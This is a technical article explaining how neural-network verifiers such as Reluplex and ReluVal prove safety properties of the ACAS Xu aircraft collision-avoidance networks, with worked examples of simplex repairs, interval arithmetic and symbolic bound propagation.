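# Symbolic interval verifiers for neural networks and their speed on the ACAS Xu benchmark

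## The ACAS Xu networks and what a verifier must prove

Verifying a neural network means proving that its outputs stay within stated limits for every input in some region, or finding an input for which they don't. Testing cannot prove that the limits hold, because even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, and a network that stays within the limits on millions of samples may still exceed them somewhere in between. A verifier is a program that works from the network's weights instead.

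Symbolic interval verifiers compute a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as linear formulas in the network's inputs, and carry these bounds forward layer by layer to bound the output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced one such tool, ReluVal, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. They reported that it ran 200 times faster on average than the best solver-based tool of the time, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had presented in *Reluplex*. ReluVal's successor, Neurify, followed later in 2018.

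That figure, like many later ones in the field, comes from one family of test problems, a set of 45 small networks that give collision-avoidance advice to an unmanned aircraft. How much the speed-ups matter depends on the networks and on exactly what the tools proved about them.

### From lookup table to networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that alerts pilots to traffic on a collision course. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and penalties. They solve it in advance by dynamic programming and store the result in a table that gives a score for each possible advisory in every encounter state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the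 best score.

The table's size is a problem. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) counts 120 million states with five scores each. Those 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB, even though the original table had already been thinned out by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something that would run on old ones. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the practical target at under 120 MB.

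The 2016 group trained one network to imitate the table, using a loss function that penalized errors most heavily when they were likely to change the chosen advisory. The network had about 600,000 parameters and occupied 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it led to about 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table did, apparently because a continuous function estimates values between table entries better than rounding to the nearest entry does.

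The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore split the training data into 45 parts and trained a small network on each. Only one network runs for any given state, which brought the running time slightly below the table's. Their published networks have 45 neurons per hidden layer and the benchmark networks have 50, so the two sets are closely related but not identical. Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, described the benchmark networks as an early prototype.

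### Does any real ACAS Xu use a neural network?

As far as public documents show, the version of ACAS Xu tested on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014 almost certainly did not use neural networks. The first paper on compressing the system's lookup table into a network appeared two years later. Wang and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their introduction that ACAS Xu uses deep neural networks and that NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration had tested it successfully.

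The system has since become a standard based on lookup tables. RTCA (2020), the American body that writes avionics standards, issued it as DO-386 in December 2020. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-275 and lists a revision as a draft with a target date of June 2026. The extract of the algorithm description on GlobalSpec leaves the optimization of "the lookup tables" to another document and doesn't mention networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, state that the operational logic consists of certified lookup tables.

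They also measured how faithfully five of the 45 benchmark networks, one for each previous advisory, copy those tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99% of states where the table advises no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. The networks probably learned from a different version of the tables, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tables in the 2026 comparison hold about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or some 450 million in all, while the table that Julian and colleagues described holds 120 million. Either way, a proof about a benchmark network does not carry over to the system that aircraft would fly with.

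### Inputs, advisories and the 45 indices

Each network takes five numbers that describe two aircraft seen from above, the "ownship" and the "intruder":

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
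| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |

Both angles are measured counterclockwise and range from −π to π, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (COC, no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score. The formulas in both compression papers select the highest score instead, so the two conventions are easy to confuse.

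The system selects the network using two more quantities. One is the previous advisory, which it needs so that it doesn't keep changing its advice. The other is τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes one of nine values: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. N(a,b) denotes the network for the a-th previous advisory, in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and the b-th value of τ. For example, N(2,3) is the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and τ = 5.

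### The verification question

All 45 networks have the same shape: six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with every neuron connected to the whole layer before it. Write x for the five inputs and set h₀ = x. Then

$$z_k = W_k h_{k-1} + c_k, \qquad h_k = \max(0, z_k) \quad (k = 1,\dots,6), \qquad f(x) = W_7 h_6 + c_7 .$$

Each network's matrices W and vectors c contain 13,305 numbers in total, which are fixed once training ends. The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is applied to each neuron separately. It leaves a positive value unchanged (the neuron is *active*) and turns a negative one into zero (*inactive*). Without it, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, which would be easy to verify.

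A property consists of an input box B, which gives a range for each of the five inputs, and a condition P on the outputs. The property *holds* if P(f(x)) is true for every x in B. Otherwise it is *violated*, and any x in B that makes P(f(x)) false is a counterexample.

In practice a verifier searches for a counterexample, so its input is the negation of the property. If the property is that COC must not have the lowest score, a counterexample is a point in the input box where the COC score is no higher than any of the other four, so four linear inequalities must all hold. If the property is that "strong right" must have the lowest score, a counterexample needs only one other advisory with a lower score, so the verifier has four alternatives to rule out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) therefore follows the custom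 of writing "unsat" when the property holds, because no counterexample can satisfy the constraints, and "sat" when it is violated.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports "holds" for a property that is violated. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness sets no bound on the time needed, so a complete verifier can still reach its time limit without a verdict. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the scores, but "holds" is harder to check because it is a claim about infinitely many points.

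### Why 300 neurons are hard

A pattern that specifies whether each of the 300 ReLUs is active or inactive turns every max(0, z) into either z or 0, which reduces the network to a linear function. Linear programming can then quickly decide whether a counterexample exists under that pattern. A verifier that checked every pattern would be sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰.

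Most of these patterns cannot occur for any input. Because the network has only five inputs, the 50 neurons of one layer can divide a region of the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸. This is far fewer than the total number of patterns, but still far too many to enumerate.

The number of possible patterns in a given problem depends on how many neurons are *unstable*, meaning that their z can be either negative or positive within the box. The z of a stable neuron stays on one side of zero throughout the box, so k unstable neurons allow at most 2ᵏ patterns. A smaller box generally has fewer unstable neurons. The verifier needs good bounds on z to recognize stable neurons, because loose bounds can make them look unstable.

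Katz and colleagues proved that the verification question for ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating logical formulas into networks. For example, if q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "or". A verifier that was fast and complete on every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast verification of the ACAS Xu networks.

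### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues published ten properties, φ1 to φ10, with the networks each one applies to. The four that they checked on many networks are these:

| | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1,500 |
| φ2 | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | COC score is not the highest |
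| φ3 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | ≥ 3.10 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest |
| φ4 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | ≥ 1,000 | 700 to 800 | COC score is not the lowest |

Where the table gives only one limit, the other is the edge of the input domain. The maximum distance is 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), and the limit for angles is π. The maximum speed is 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft, and the intruder's minimum speed is zero.

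φ1 and φ2 share a box, in which a slow intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. COC ought to look attractive there, and φ2 asks only that it not be the *worst* of the five options. In φ3 the intruder is dead ahead and flying towards the ownship. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart, and the network must advise a turn of some kind. In φ4 both fly in the same direction and the ownship is catching up, with roughly three to nine seconds to go. Neither φ3 nor φ4 specifies which way to turn.

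The other six concern one network each:

- φ5, on N(1,1): if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right".
- φ6, on N(1,1): if the intruder is far away and well off the nose, the advisory is COC. The intruder may be on either side, so this property has two input boxes.
- φ7, on N(1,9): with 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost, the network never advises a strong turn. The box is the entire input domain.
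- φ8, on N(2,9): with the same 100 seconds and a previous "weak left", the advisory is COC or "weak left".
- φ9, on N(3,3): a nearby intruder produces "strong left" even though the previous advisory was "weak right".
- φ10, on N(4,5): if the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC.

The ReluVal authors later added five more, φ11 to φ15, which the competition does not use.

These properties are researchers' expectations of sensible behaviour, not certification requirements, so a violation is not necessarily a fault. When φ2 failed on nearly every network they tried, Katz and colleagues accepted the result because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Their counterexample to φ8, however, revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table.

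Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the lookup tables themselves and reported that several fail there, which led them to ask where the ground truth of the system lies. The failures of φ5 and φ7 matter less, because they occur only in tables for previous advisories that the original definitions never covered. For the previous advisory that Katz and colleagues specified, each of φ5 to φ10 holds in the tables, and φ3 and φ4 hold in all five tables. φ1 and φ2 fail in three of the five. Both are statements about scores, but the 2026 encoding keeps only the winning advisory, so the check must have used some restatement of them.

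### 171 or 186 instances

An instance is one network paired with one property and a time limit. Published totals for ACAS Xu differ partly because authors count different instances.

In the 2017 selection, φ1 applies to all 45 networks and φ2 to the 36 whose previous advisory was not COC. φ3 and φ4 each apply to 42 networks, all except N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). In those three, the previous advisory was COC and vertical separation will last at least another minute, so COC may be a good advisory even with an intruder straight ahead. With the six single-network properties, the total is 45 + 36 + 42 + 42 + 6 = 171 instances.

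The competition drops these exclusions. Ladner and colleagues list φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, a practice they trace to later work by the Reluplex team, plus the same six single instances, for a total of 186 (4 × 45 + 6). Each instance gets 116 seconds, so that all 186 just fit into the six hours the rules allow a benchmark. The 15 additional instances are φ2 on the nine networks with a previous COC, and φ3 and φ4 on the three networks excluded in 2017. Total running times over 171 and 186 instances are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same tool on the same machine.

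## 2017: Reluplex and the first ACAS Xu times

Before 2017, verifiers could handle a few dozen neurons at most. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) mentions that Pulina and Tacchella tried their 2010 approach on networks of 6 neurons, and that Scheibler and colleagues found 26 neurons a challenge in 2015. Other researchers simplified the problem. Bastani's group looked only at regions so small that no ReLU changes state, where the network is linear. Huang's group checked a finite set of points, which proves something about the whole region only if those points represent it faithfully. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and many of them can change state within the input boxes of most properties.

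### Why general solvers got stuck

The obvious tool was a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. A SAT engine picks one option wherever the constraints allow more than one, and a second solver checks whether the remaining linear constraints are consistent. If they aren't, the SAT engine backtracks and tries another option.

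An SMT solver treats each ReLU as a choice between active and inactive, so for a network with n ReLUs it may have to check all 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues also observed this worst case in practice, which limited the approach to very small networks.

The Reluplex paper compares Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, on two of the ACAS Xu networks. The tools had four hours for each of eight queries, which checked whether some output could reach a given value. (The paper labels these queries φ1 to φ8, but they are not the ACAS Xu properties of the same names.) CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices solved two in under a minute, and MathSat needed 34 minutes and 2.7 hours for the same two. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting into cases.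 Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds and the other in 93. The answer to every query was yes, so the test measured how fast the tools find a suitable input, not how fast they prove that none exists.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the same paper's proof that the problem is NP-complete. The original proof translates logical formulas into networks, which works only if every input is close to 0 or 1. The neurons that should enforce this compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and the result must lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, so it passes too. The proof must also show that every "yes" answer has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive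 neurons, which linear programming can check. Their argument also implies that the problem takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

### Simplex with broken ReLUs

Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") postpones choosing ReLU states as long as it can. It builds on the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs, but uses only its first phase, which looks for any solution rather than the best one.

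Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable, together with a list of equations called the *tableau*. Each equation expresses one *basic* variable in terms of the non-basic ones. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly, which is called an *update*, and then recalculate the basic variables from the equations. When a basic variable is outside its bounds, the algorithm has to *pivot*. It solves that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables, so that the two swap roles, and substitutes the result into the other equations. It can then move the variable that was out of bounds back within them. The swap only helps if the other variable can move in the required direction without leaving its own bounds. If no non-basic variable in the equation can, the constraints have no solution.

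Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, its value z before the ReLU and its value h afterwards. The simplex tableau links the h's of one layer to the z's of the next, but it does not link a neuron's z to its own h, so Reluplex checks separately whether h = max(0, z). If not, the pair is broken, and Reluplex repairs it by changing either h or z to match the other, with a pivot first if both are basic. It always fixes out-of-bounds variables before repairing broken pairs.

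Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons with z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, and the output y = h₁ + h₂. The query is whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. (They describe the output as always identical to the input. It is actually |x|, which is the same thing in this range.) Three auxiliary variables turn the network into a tableau:

$$a_1 = z_1 - x, \qquad a_2 = z_2 + x, \qquad a_3 = y - h_1 - h_2 .$$

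The equations describe the network if and only if all three aᵢ are 0, so each aᵢ has lower and upper bounds of 0. The h's must be at least 0, and the z's start without bounds. Every variable starts with the value 0.

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
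| Pivot a₃ with h₁, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h₁ ≠ max(0, z₁) |
| Update z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| Pivot a₂ with z₂, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex returns "sat", with x = 0.5 as the solution. If the property had been that y stays below 0.5, this x would be the counterexample. Reluplex found it with three pivots, without deciding in advance which neuron is active. The first pivot was a lucky choice. If Reluplex had swapped a₃ with h₂ instead, satisfying the second neuron's constraint would have required z₂ = 0.5 and so x = −0.5, which the query rules out, and more repairs would have followed.

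### Splitting, tighter bounds and conflicts

Repairs alone cannot prove that a property holds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) traces the start of a run with no counterexample. The network has two inputs between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂, and the output y = −h₁ − h₂. The property y > −5 holds because y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which is never below −4.

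Reluplex looks for a point with y ≤ −5 and first sets h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4. The second pair violates its ReLU constraint, so Reluplex sets z₂ to 4. That requires x₁ = x₂ = −2, which makes z₁ equal to −4 while h₁ is still 1, so the first pair now violates its constraint. The next repair violates another constraint, and the repairs could continue forever.

To stop such loops, Reluplex splits a neuron once its pair has been repaired five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. One branch adds the bound z ≥ 0 and the other z ≤ 0. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a depth-first search through a binary tree, with up to 2ᵏ branches for k undetermined neurons. If the search splits all of them, simplex can decide each branch, so the method is complete in exact arithmetic.

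The search rarely gets that far, because Reluplex keeps tightening the bounds. It puts the known bounds of the non-basic variables into an equation to get bounds for the basic one. In the example, h₂ can be at most 4, and a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 5, so h₁ must be at least 1. The same reasoning gives h₂ ≥ 1. Both neurons are therefore active, so z₁ and z₂ are both at least 1. This is impossible because z₂ = −z₁, so Reluplex proves the property without splitting. In larger networks, tightening often fixes the state of neurons that Reluplex would otherwise split.

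When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch contains no solution. Reluplex then uses conflict analysis, a technique SAT solvers also use, to find which split caused the contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo splits six to eight at once without exploring their other branches.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

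Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on all 171 instances they selected. "Depth" in the table is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in the row. The times are totals for the row.

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Time | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 41 | holds | 109.6 h | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| φ1 | 4 | timeout | | | |
| φ2 | 1 | holds | 7.7 min | 55 | 88,388 |
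| φ2 | 35 | violated | 22.9 h | 44 | 284,515 |
| φ3 | 42 | holds | 7.8 h | 22 | 52,080 |
| φ4 | 42 | holds | 3.5 h | 21 | 23,940 |
| φ5 | 1 | holds | 5.4 h | 46 | 58,914 |
| φ6 | 1 | holds | 50.1 h | 50 | 548,496 |
| φ7 | 1 | timeout | | | |
| φ8 | 1 | violated | 11.1 h | 69 | 116,697 |
| φ9 | 1 | holds | 27.7 h | 48 | 227,002 |
| φ10 | 1 | holds | 5.5 h | 49 | 88,520 |

Reluplex reached a verdict on 166 instances, finding that the property holds in 130 and is violated in 36. These runs took just over ten days of computing in total, 45% of it on φ1. The paper does not state their time limit, but it must have been far above the four hours allowed in the solver comparison, since φ6 took 50 hours on one network. The paper does not state the hardware either, so anyone computing a speed-up over Reluplex has to rerun it or accept times from an unknown machine.

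Average times differed greatly between properties. An instance of φ4 took five minutes on average, while one of φ1 took 2.7 hours, excluding the four φ1 instances that never finished. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the input box, which is far smaller for φ3 and φ4 than for φ1. φ7, the single-network property that timed out, has the largest box.

A separate experiment shows the effect of box size more directly. Katz and colleagues took five points in the input space of one network and tested whether the advisory stays the same when every input may shift by up to δ. At one of the points, Reluplex proved within 6 seconds that it does for δ = 0.01. The proof took 22 minutes for δ = 0.05 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

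The depths of 21 to 69 mean that the search typically split only 7 to 23% of the 300 ReLUs, even on its longest branches. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest. This is the main reason Reluplex succeeded where the general solvers failed. A φ1 instance needed about 37,000 splits on average, far fewer than the worst case of 2³⁰⁰.

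Bunel and colleagues independently tested Reluplex on 188 ACAS Xu instances, with one processor core and a two-hour limit per instance. It solved 79% of them, more than any other existing method they tried.

### Where the time went

Dividing the ten days by the three million splits gives about 0.29 seconds per split. Bunel and colleagues measured a similar 0.30 seconds per subproblem on their own machine. A run was slow both because each subproblem took a noticeable fraction of a second and because there were so many.

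Most of the work within a subproblem is pivoting. A large network can need millions of pivots, which must run in sequence because each starts from the values and equations the previous one produced. Written like the small example, an ACAS Xu network has a fixed 305 equations, each with up to 610 non-basic variables. At first only about 13,000 of these 186,000 coefficients are non-zero, but substitution can make the rest non-zero, which gives each pivot more numbers to update. Katz and colleagues used ordinary double-precision arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds the tableau if it exceeds 10⁻⁶. As they acknowledge, this does not guarantee soundness.

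The number of subproblems depends on how early Reluplex can recognize that a branch contains no counterexample, and for that it needs good bounds. Suppose a neuron's z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Until Reluplex splits the neuron, its linear constraints require only that h be at least 0, at least z and at most u. Planet, the verifier that Ehlers presented shortly after Reluplex appeared, replaces the last of these with a sloping line:

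$$h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

If z can range from −1 to 1, the true output at z = −1 is 0. Planet's sloping line allows only 0 there, but Reluplex's constant cap allows anything up to 1. In the two-neuron network above, the constant caps permit an output as low as −8, while the sloping lines limit h₁ + h₂ to 4, which gives the true minimum of −4 straight away. Reluplex had to make up the difference by tightening bounds, but its tightening rule combines the extreme values of the variables in an equation as if they could all occur together. From the ranges of z₁ and z₂ alone, their sum could be anything between −8 and 8, although it is always zero.

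Ehlers tested how much the sloping lines matter on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. With Planet's constraints added, both became usable, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. But on the deeper ACAS Xu networks, Planet solved fewer instances than Reluplex. The quality of Planet's lines depends on the ranges [l, u] used to draw them, and Planet does not rebuild the whole approximation as the search narrows the problem.

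Bunel and colleagues pointed out that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of *branch and bound*, a loop that bounds the output, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats on each part. Their own version split the input box and recomputed every neuron's bounds on each part. Each subproblem took 1.8 seconds, six times as long as in Reluplex, but the search needed far fewer of them. It solved 98% of the instances with a one-hour limit, and matched Reluplex's 79% in about a hundredth of the time. The gain came from the recomputed bounds and from quickly estimating, before each split, which input was best to split. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself.

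## 2018: ReluVal and symbolic interval propagation

Like the method of Bunel and colleagues, ReluVal splits the input box and recomputes every neuron's bounds on each part. It gets those bounds from a few matrix multiplications, without a simplex tableau or a solver, so each subproblem takes very little computation. Wang and colleagues present the task as a security problem in which an attacker flying the intruder can choose any input in the box, and the network must respond acceptably to every one. They reported the average speed-up of 200 times and verdicts on all fifteen properties, φ1 to φ15, including φ7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

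### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. As Caprani, Madsen and Nielsen (2002) recount in *Introduction to Interval Analysis*, Ramon Moore introduced it in 1959 to keep track of the errors that inexact inputs, rounding and approximation cause in a computed result. A ReLU network needs only three of its rules:

- **Addition:** [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
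- **Multiplication by a weight w:** [a, b] becomes [wa, wb] if w is positive and [wb, wa] if w is negative, because a negative factor reverses the order.
- **ReLU:** [a, b] becomes [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

A verifier can apply these rules layer by layer, starting from the input box. Each rule produces an interval that contains every possible result, so the final interval contains every output the network can give on the box. If all values in that interval satisfy the property, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the interval may also contain values that the network never produces.

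Wang and colleagues show how this happens with a network that has two inputs: x, which ranges from 4 to 6, and y, which ranges from 1 to 5. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

Since 2x lies in [8, 12] and 3y in [3, 15], the neuron 2x + 3y lies in [11, 27]. The neuron x + y lies in [5, 11]. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Subtracting the intervals gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property.

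The value 22 is impossible because it would require both 2x + 3y = 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and x + y = 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x and y, a flaw known as the *dependency problem*. In a network with six hidden layers, where every neuron depends on the same five inputs, the resulting error can grow with each layer.

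There are two remedies. The verifier can cut the box into smaller pieces, on which the neurons vary less, or it can keep the formulas:

| Method | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, whole box | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| Intervals, y from 1 to 3 | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| Intervals, y from 3 to 5 | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |
| Formulas, whole box | 2x + 3y | x + y | x + 2y, so [6, 16] |

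Bisecting y gives [2, 16] and [6, 20], so the output lies in [2, 20] and the property holds. Keeping the formulas gives the exact range without splitting. Subtracting x + y from 2x + 3y leaves x + 2y, which ranges from 4 + 2 = 6 to 6 + 10 = 16.

### Carrying formulas through the layers

ReluVal gives each neuron a *symbolic interval*, a lower and an upper bound that are both linear formulas in the network's inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, each formula has six coefficients, one for each of the five inputs and one constant.

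Suppose a neuron computes z = Σ wᵢhᵢ + c from the neurons hᵢ of the layer before. Write $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ for the lower and upper formulas of hᵢ. A positive weight takes a lower bound to a lower bound, while a negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one. Hence

$$\underline{z} = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,\underline{h}_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,\overline{h}_i + c, \qquad \overline{z} = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,\overline{h}_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,\underline{h}_i + c .$$

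In the first hidden layer, the lower and upper formulas are both the neuron's weighted sum. As long as they are the same, a linear layer adds no error.

To find a neuron's state, ReluVal needs the smallest and largest values of these formulas over the box. For a formula a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ, and a box whose i-th side has midpoint mᵢ and half-width rᵢ, they are

$$a_0 + \sum_i a_i m_i \;\pm\; \sum_i |a_i|\, r_i .$$

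For x + 2y in the example, this gives 11 ± 5, or 6 and 16 again.

At each ReLU, ReluVal distinguishes three cases:

| State of the neuron | Test | Lower bound after the ReLU | Upper bound after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | minimum of the lower formula ≥ 0 | same formula | same formula |
| Inactive | maximum of the upper formula ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | neither | 0 | same formula if its minimum is ≥ 0, otherwise its maximum |

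Replacing a formula with a number in this way is called *concretization*. The number is a valid bound, but it no longer depends on the inputs, so later layers can't cancel it against anything. In the first hidden layer, ReluVal concretizes every unstable neuron, because the neuron's upper formula goes negative whenever its lower one does. In later layers the two formulas may differ, so the lower one can go negative while the upper one stays positive throughout the box. ReluVal then keeps the upper formula.

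The rule for unstable neurons in the table follows the pseudocode in the ReluVal paper. A verifier that followed the paper's prose literally would keep the upper formula whenever its maximum is positive, even if the formula is negative elsewhere in the box. This is unsound, because the verifier could then "prove" false properties. For example, a network might compute x + max(0, y − x), with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.5. The upper formula y − x has a maximum of 0.5, so the verifier would keep it and compute the output's upper bound as x + (y − x) = y, which never exceeds 0.5. But at x = 1 and y = 0 the output is 1, because y − x is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. The rule in the table instead sets the neuron's upper bound to the constant 0.5, which gives the output a loose but correct upper bound of x + 0.5, at most 1.5. Liu and colleagues state the rule in the same form as the pseudocode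 and include the constants c, which the ReluVal paper's formulas omit.

Wang and colleagues prove that symbolic bounds always contain the true output range and are never wider than those of plain interval arithmetic. ReluVal also rounds all bounds outward so that floating-point errors don't invalidate them.

Computing the bounds for one box takes about 156,000 multiplications, because each of the 13,000 weights in an ACAS Xu network multiplies two formulas with six coefficients each. A modern processor core can do that in well under a millisecond, while Reluplex needed about 0.3 seconds per subproblem.

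ReluVal's bounds are not always tighter than Reluplex's. In the two-neuron network from Bunel and colleagues, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ and both inputs between −2 and 2, both neurons are unstable. ReluVal concretizes each to the range from 0 to 4, so its lower bound for the output −h₁ − h₂ is −8. Reluplex's constant caps give the same bound. The true minimum is −4, so the output does stay above −5, but ReluVal has to split to prove it.

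### The refinement loop

ReluVal starts with the whole input box and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the output bounds on the current box. If they satisfy the property, this box is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the result violates the property, report the midpoint as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, bisect the range of one input and put both halves on the list of boxes to check.

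ReluVal has proved the property once the list is empty. If the search reaches a preset limit first, ReluVal reports a timeout. The survey *When to Trust AI* (2023) classifies this procedure as branch and bound, with symbolic intervals for bounding and input splitting for branching.

On the two-neuron network, the loop starts with a bound of −8, and the output at the midpoint (0, 0) is 0, which doesn't violate the property. Bisecting x₁ leaves both neurons unstable in each half, but one of them can now reach only 2, which raises the bound to −6. Bisecting x₂ then gives four quarters. Where both inputs are positive, z₁ is active and z₂ is inactive, so the output is exactly −x₁ − x₂ and its minimum is −4. By symmetry, the minimum is also −4 where both inputs are negative. In the other two quarters, both neurons are still unstable, but each can reach only 2, so the bound is −4. ReluVal has therefore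 proved the property after checking seven boxes.

Smaller boxes therefore make some neurons stable and reduce the error that ReluVal makes when it concretizes the others. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), a later paper from Bunel's group, also supports input splitting, noting that a smaller input box makes it easy to recompute tighter bounds in every layer, while fixing the state of one ReLU may not improve the bounds of the layers before it.

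Comparing the outputs with the property can add further error. According to Liu and colleagues, ReluVal converts each output's formulas into a numerical interval and compares the resulting box with the allowed outputs. Most ACAS Xu properties compare one score with another. The intervals of two scores can overlap even if one score is lower than the other at every point of the input box, and ReluVal then has to split the input box further.

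#### Which input to bisect

The choice of which input to bisect matters even in the first example. Bisecting y proved that the output stays at or below 20, but bisecting x at 5 gives output intervals of [1, 20] and [2, 21], which don't prove it because the second extends above 20.

ReluVal chooses which input to bisect by *influence analysis*, which estimates how strongly each input can affect the output. It first computes an interval for the gradient of the output with respect to each input, working backwards from the weights of the last layer. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the neuron is active, by 0 if it is inactive and by the interval [0, 1] if it is unstable, then multiplies by the weights of the layer before. ReluVal scores each input by multiplying the largest absolute value in its gradient interval by the width of its range, and bisects the input with the highest score.

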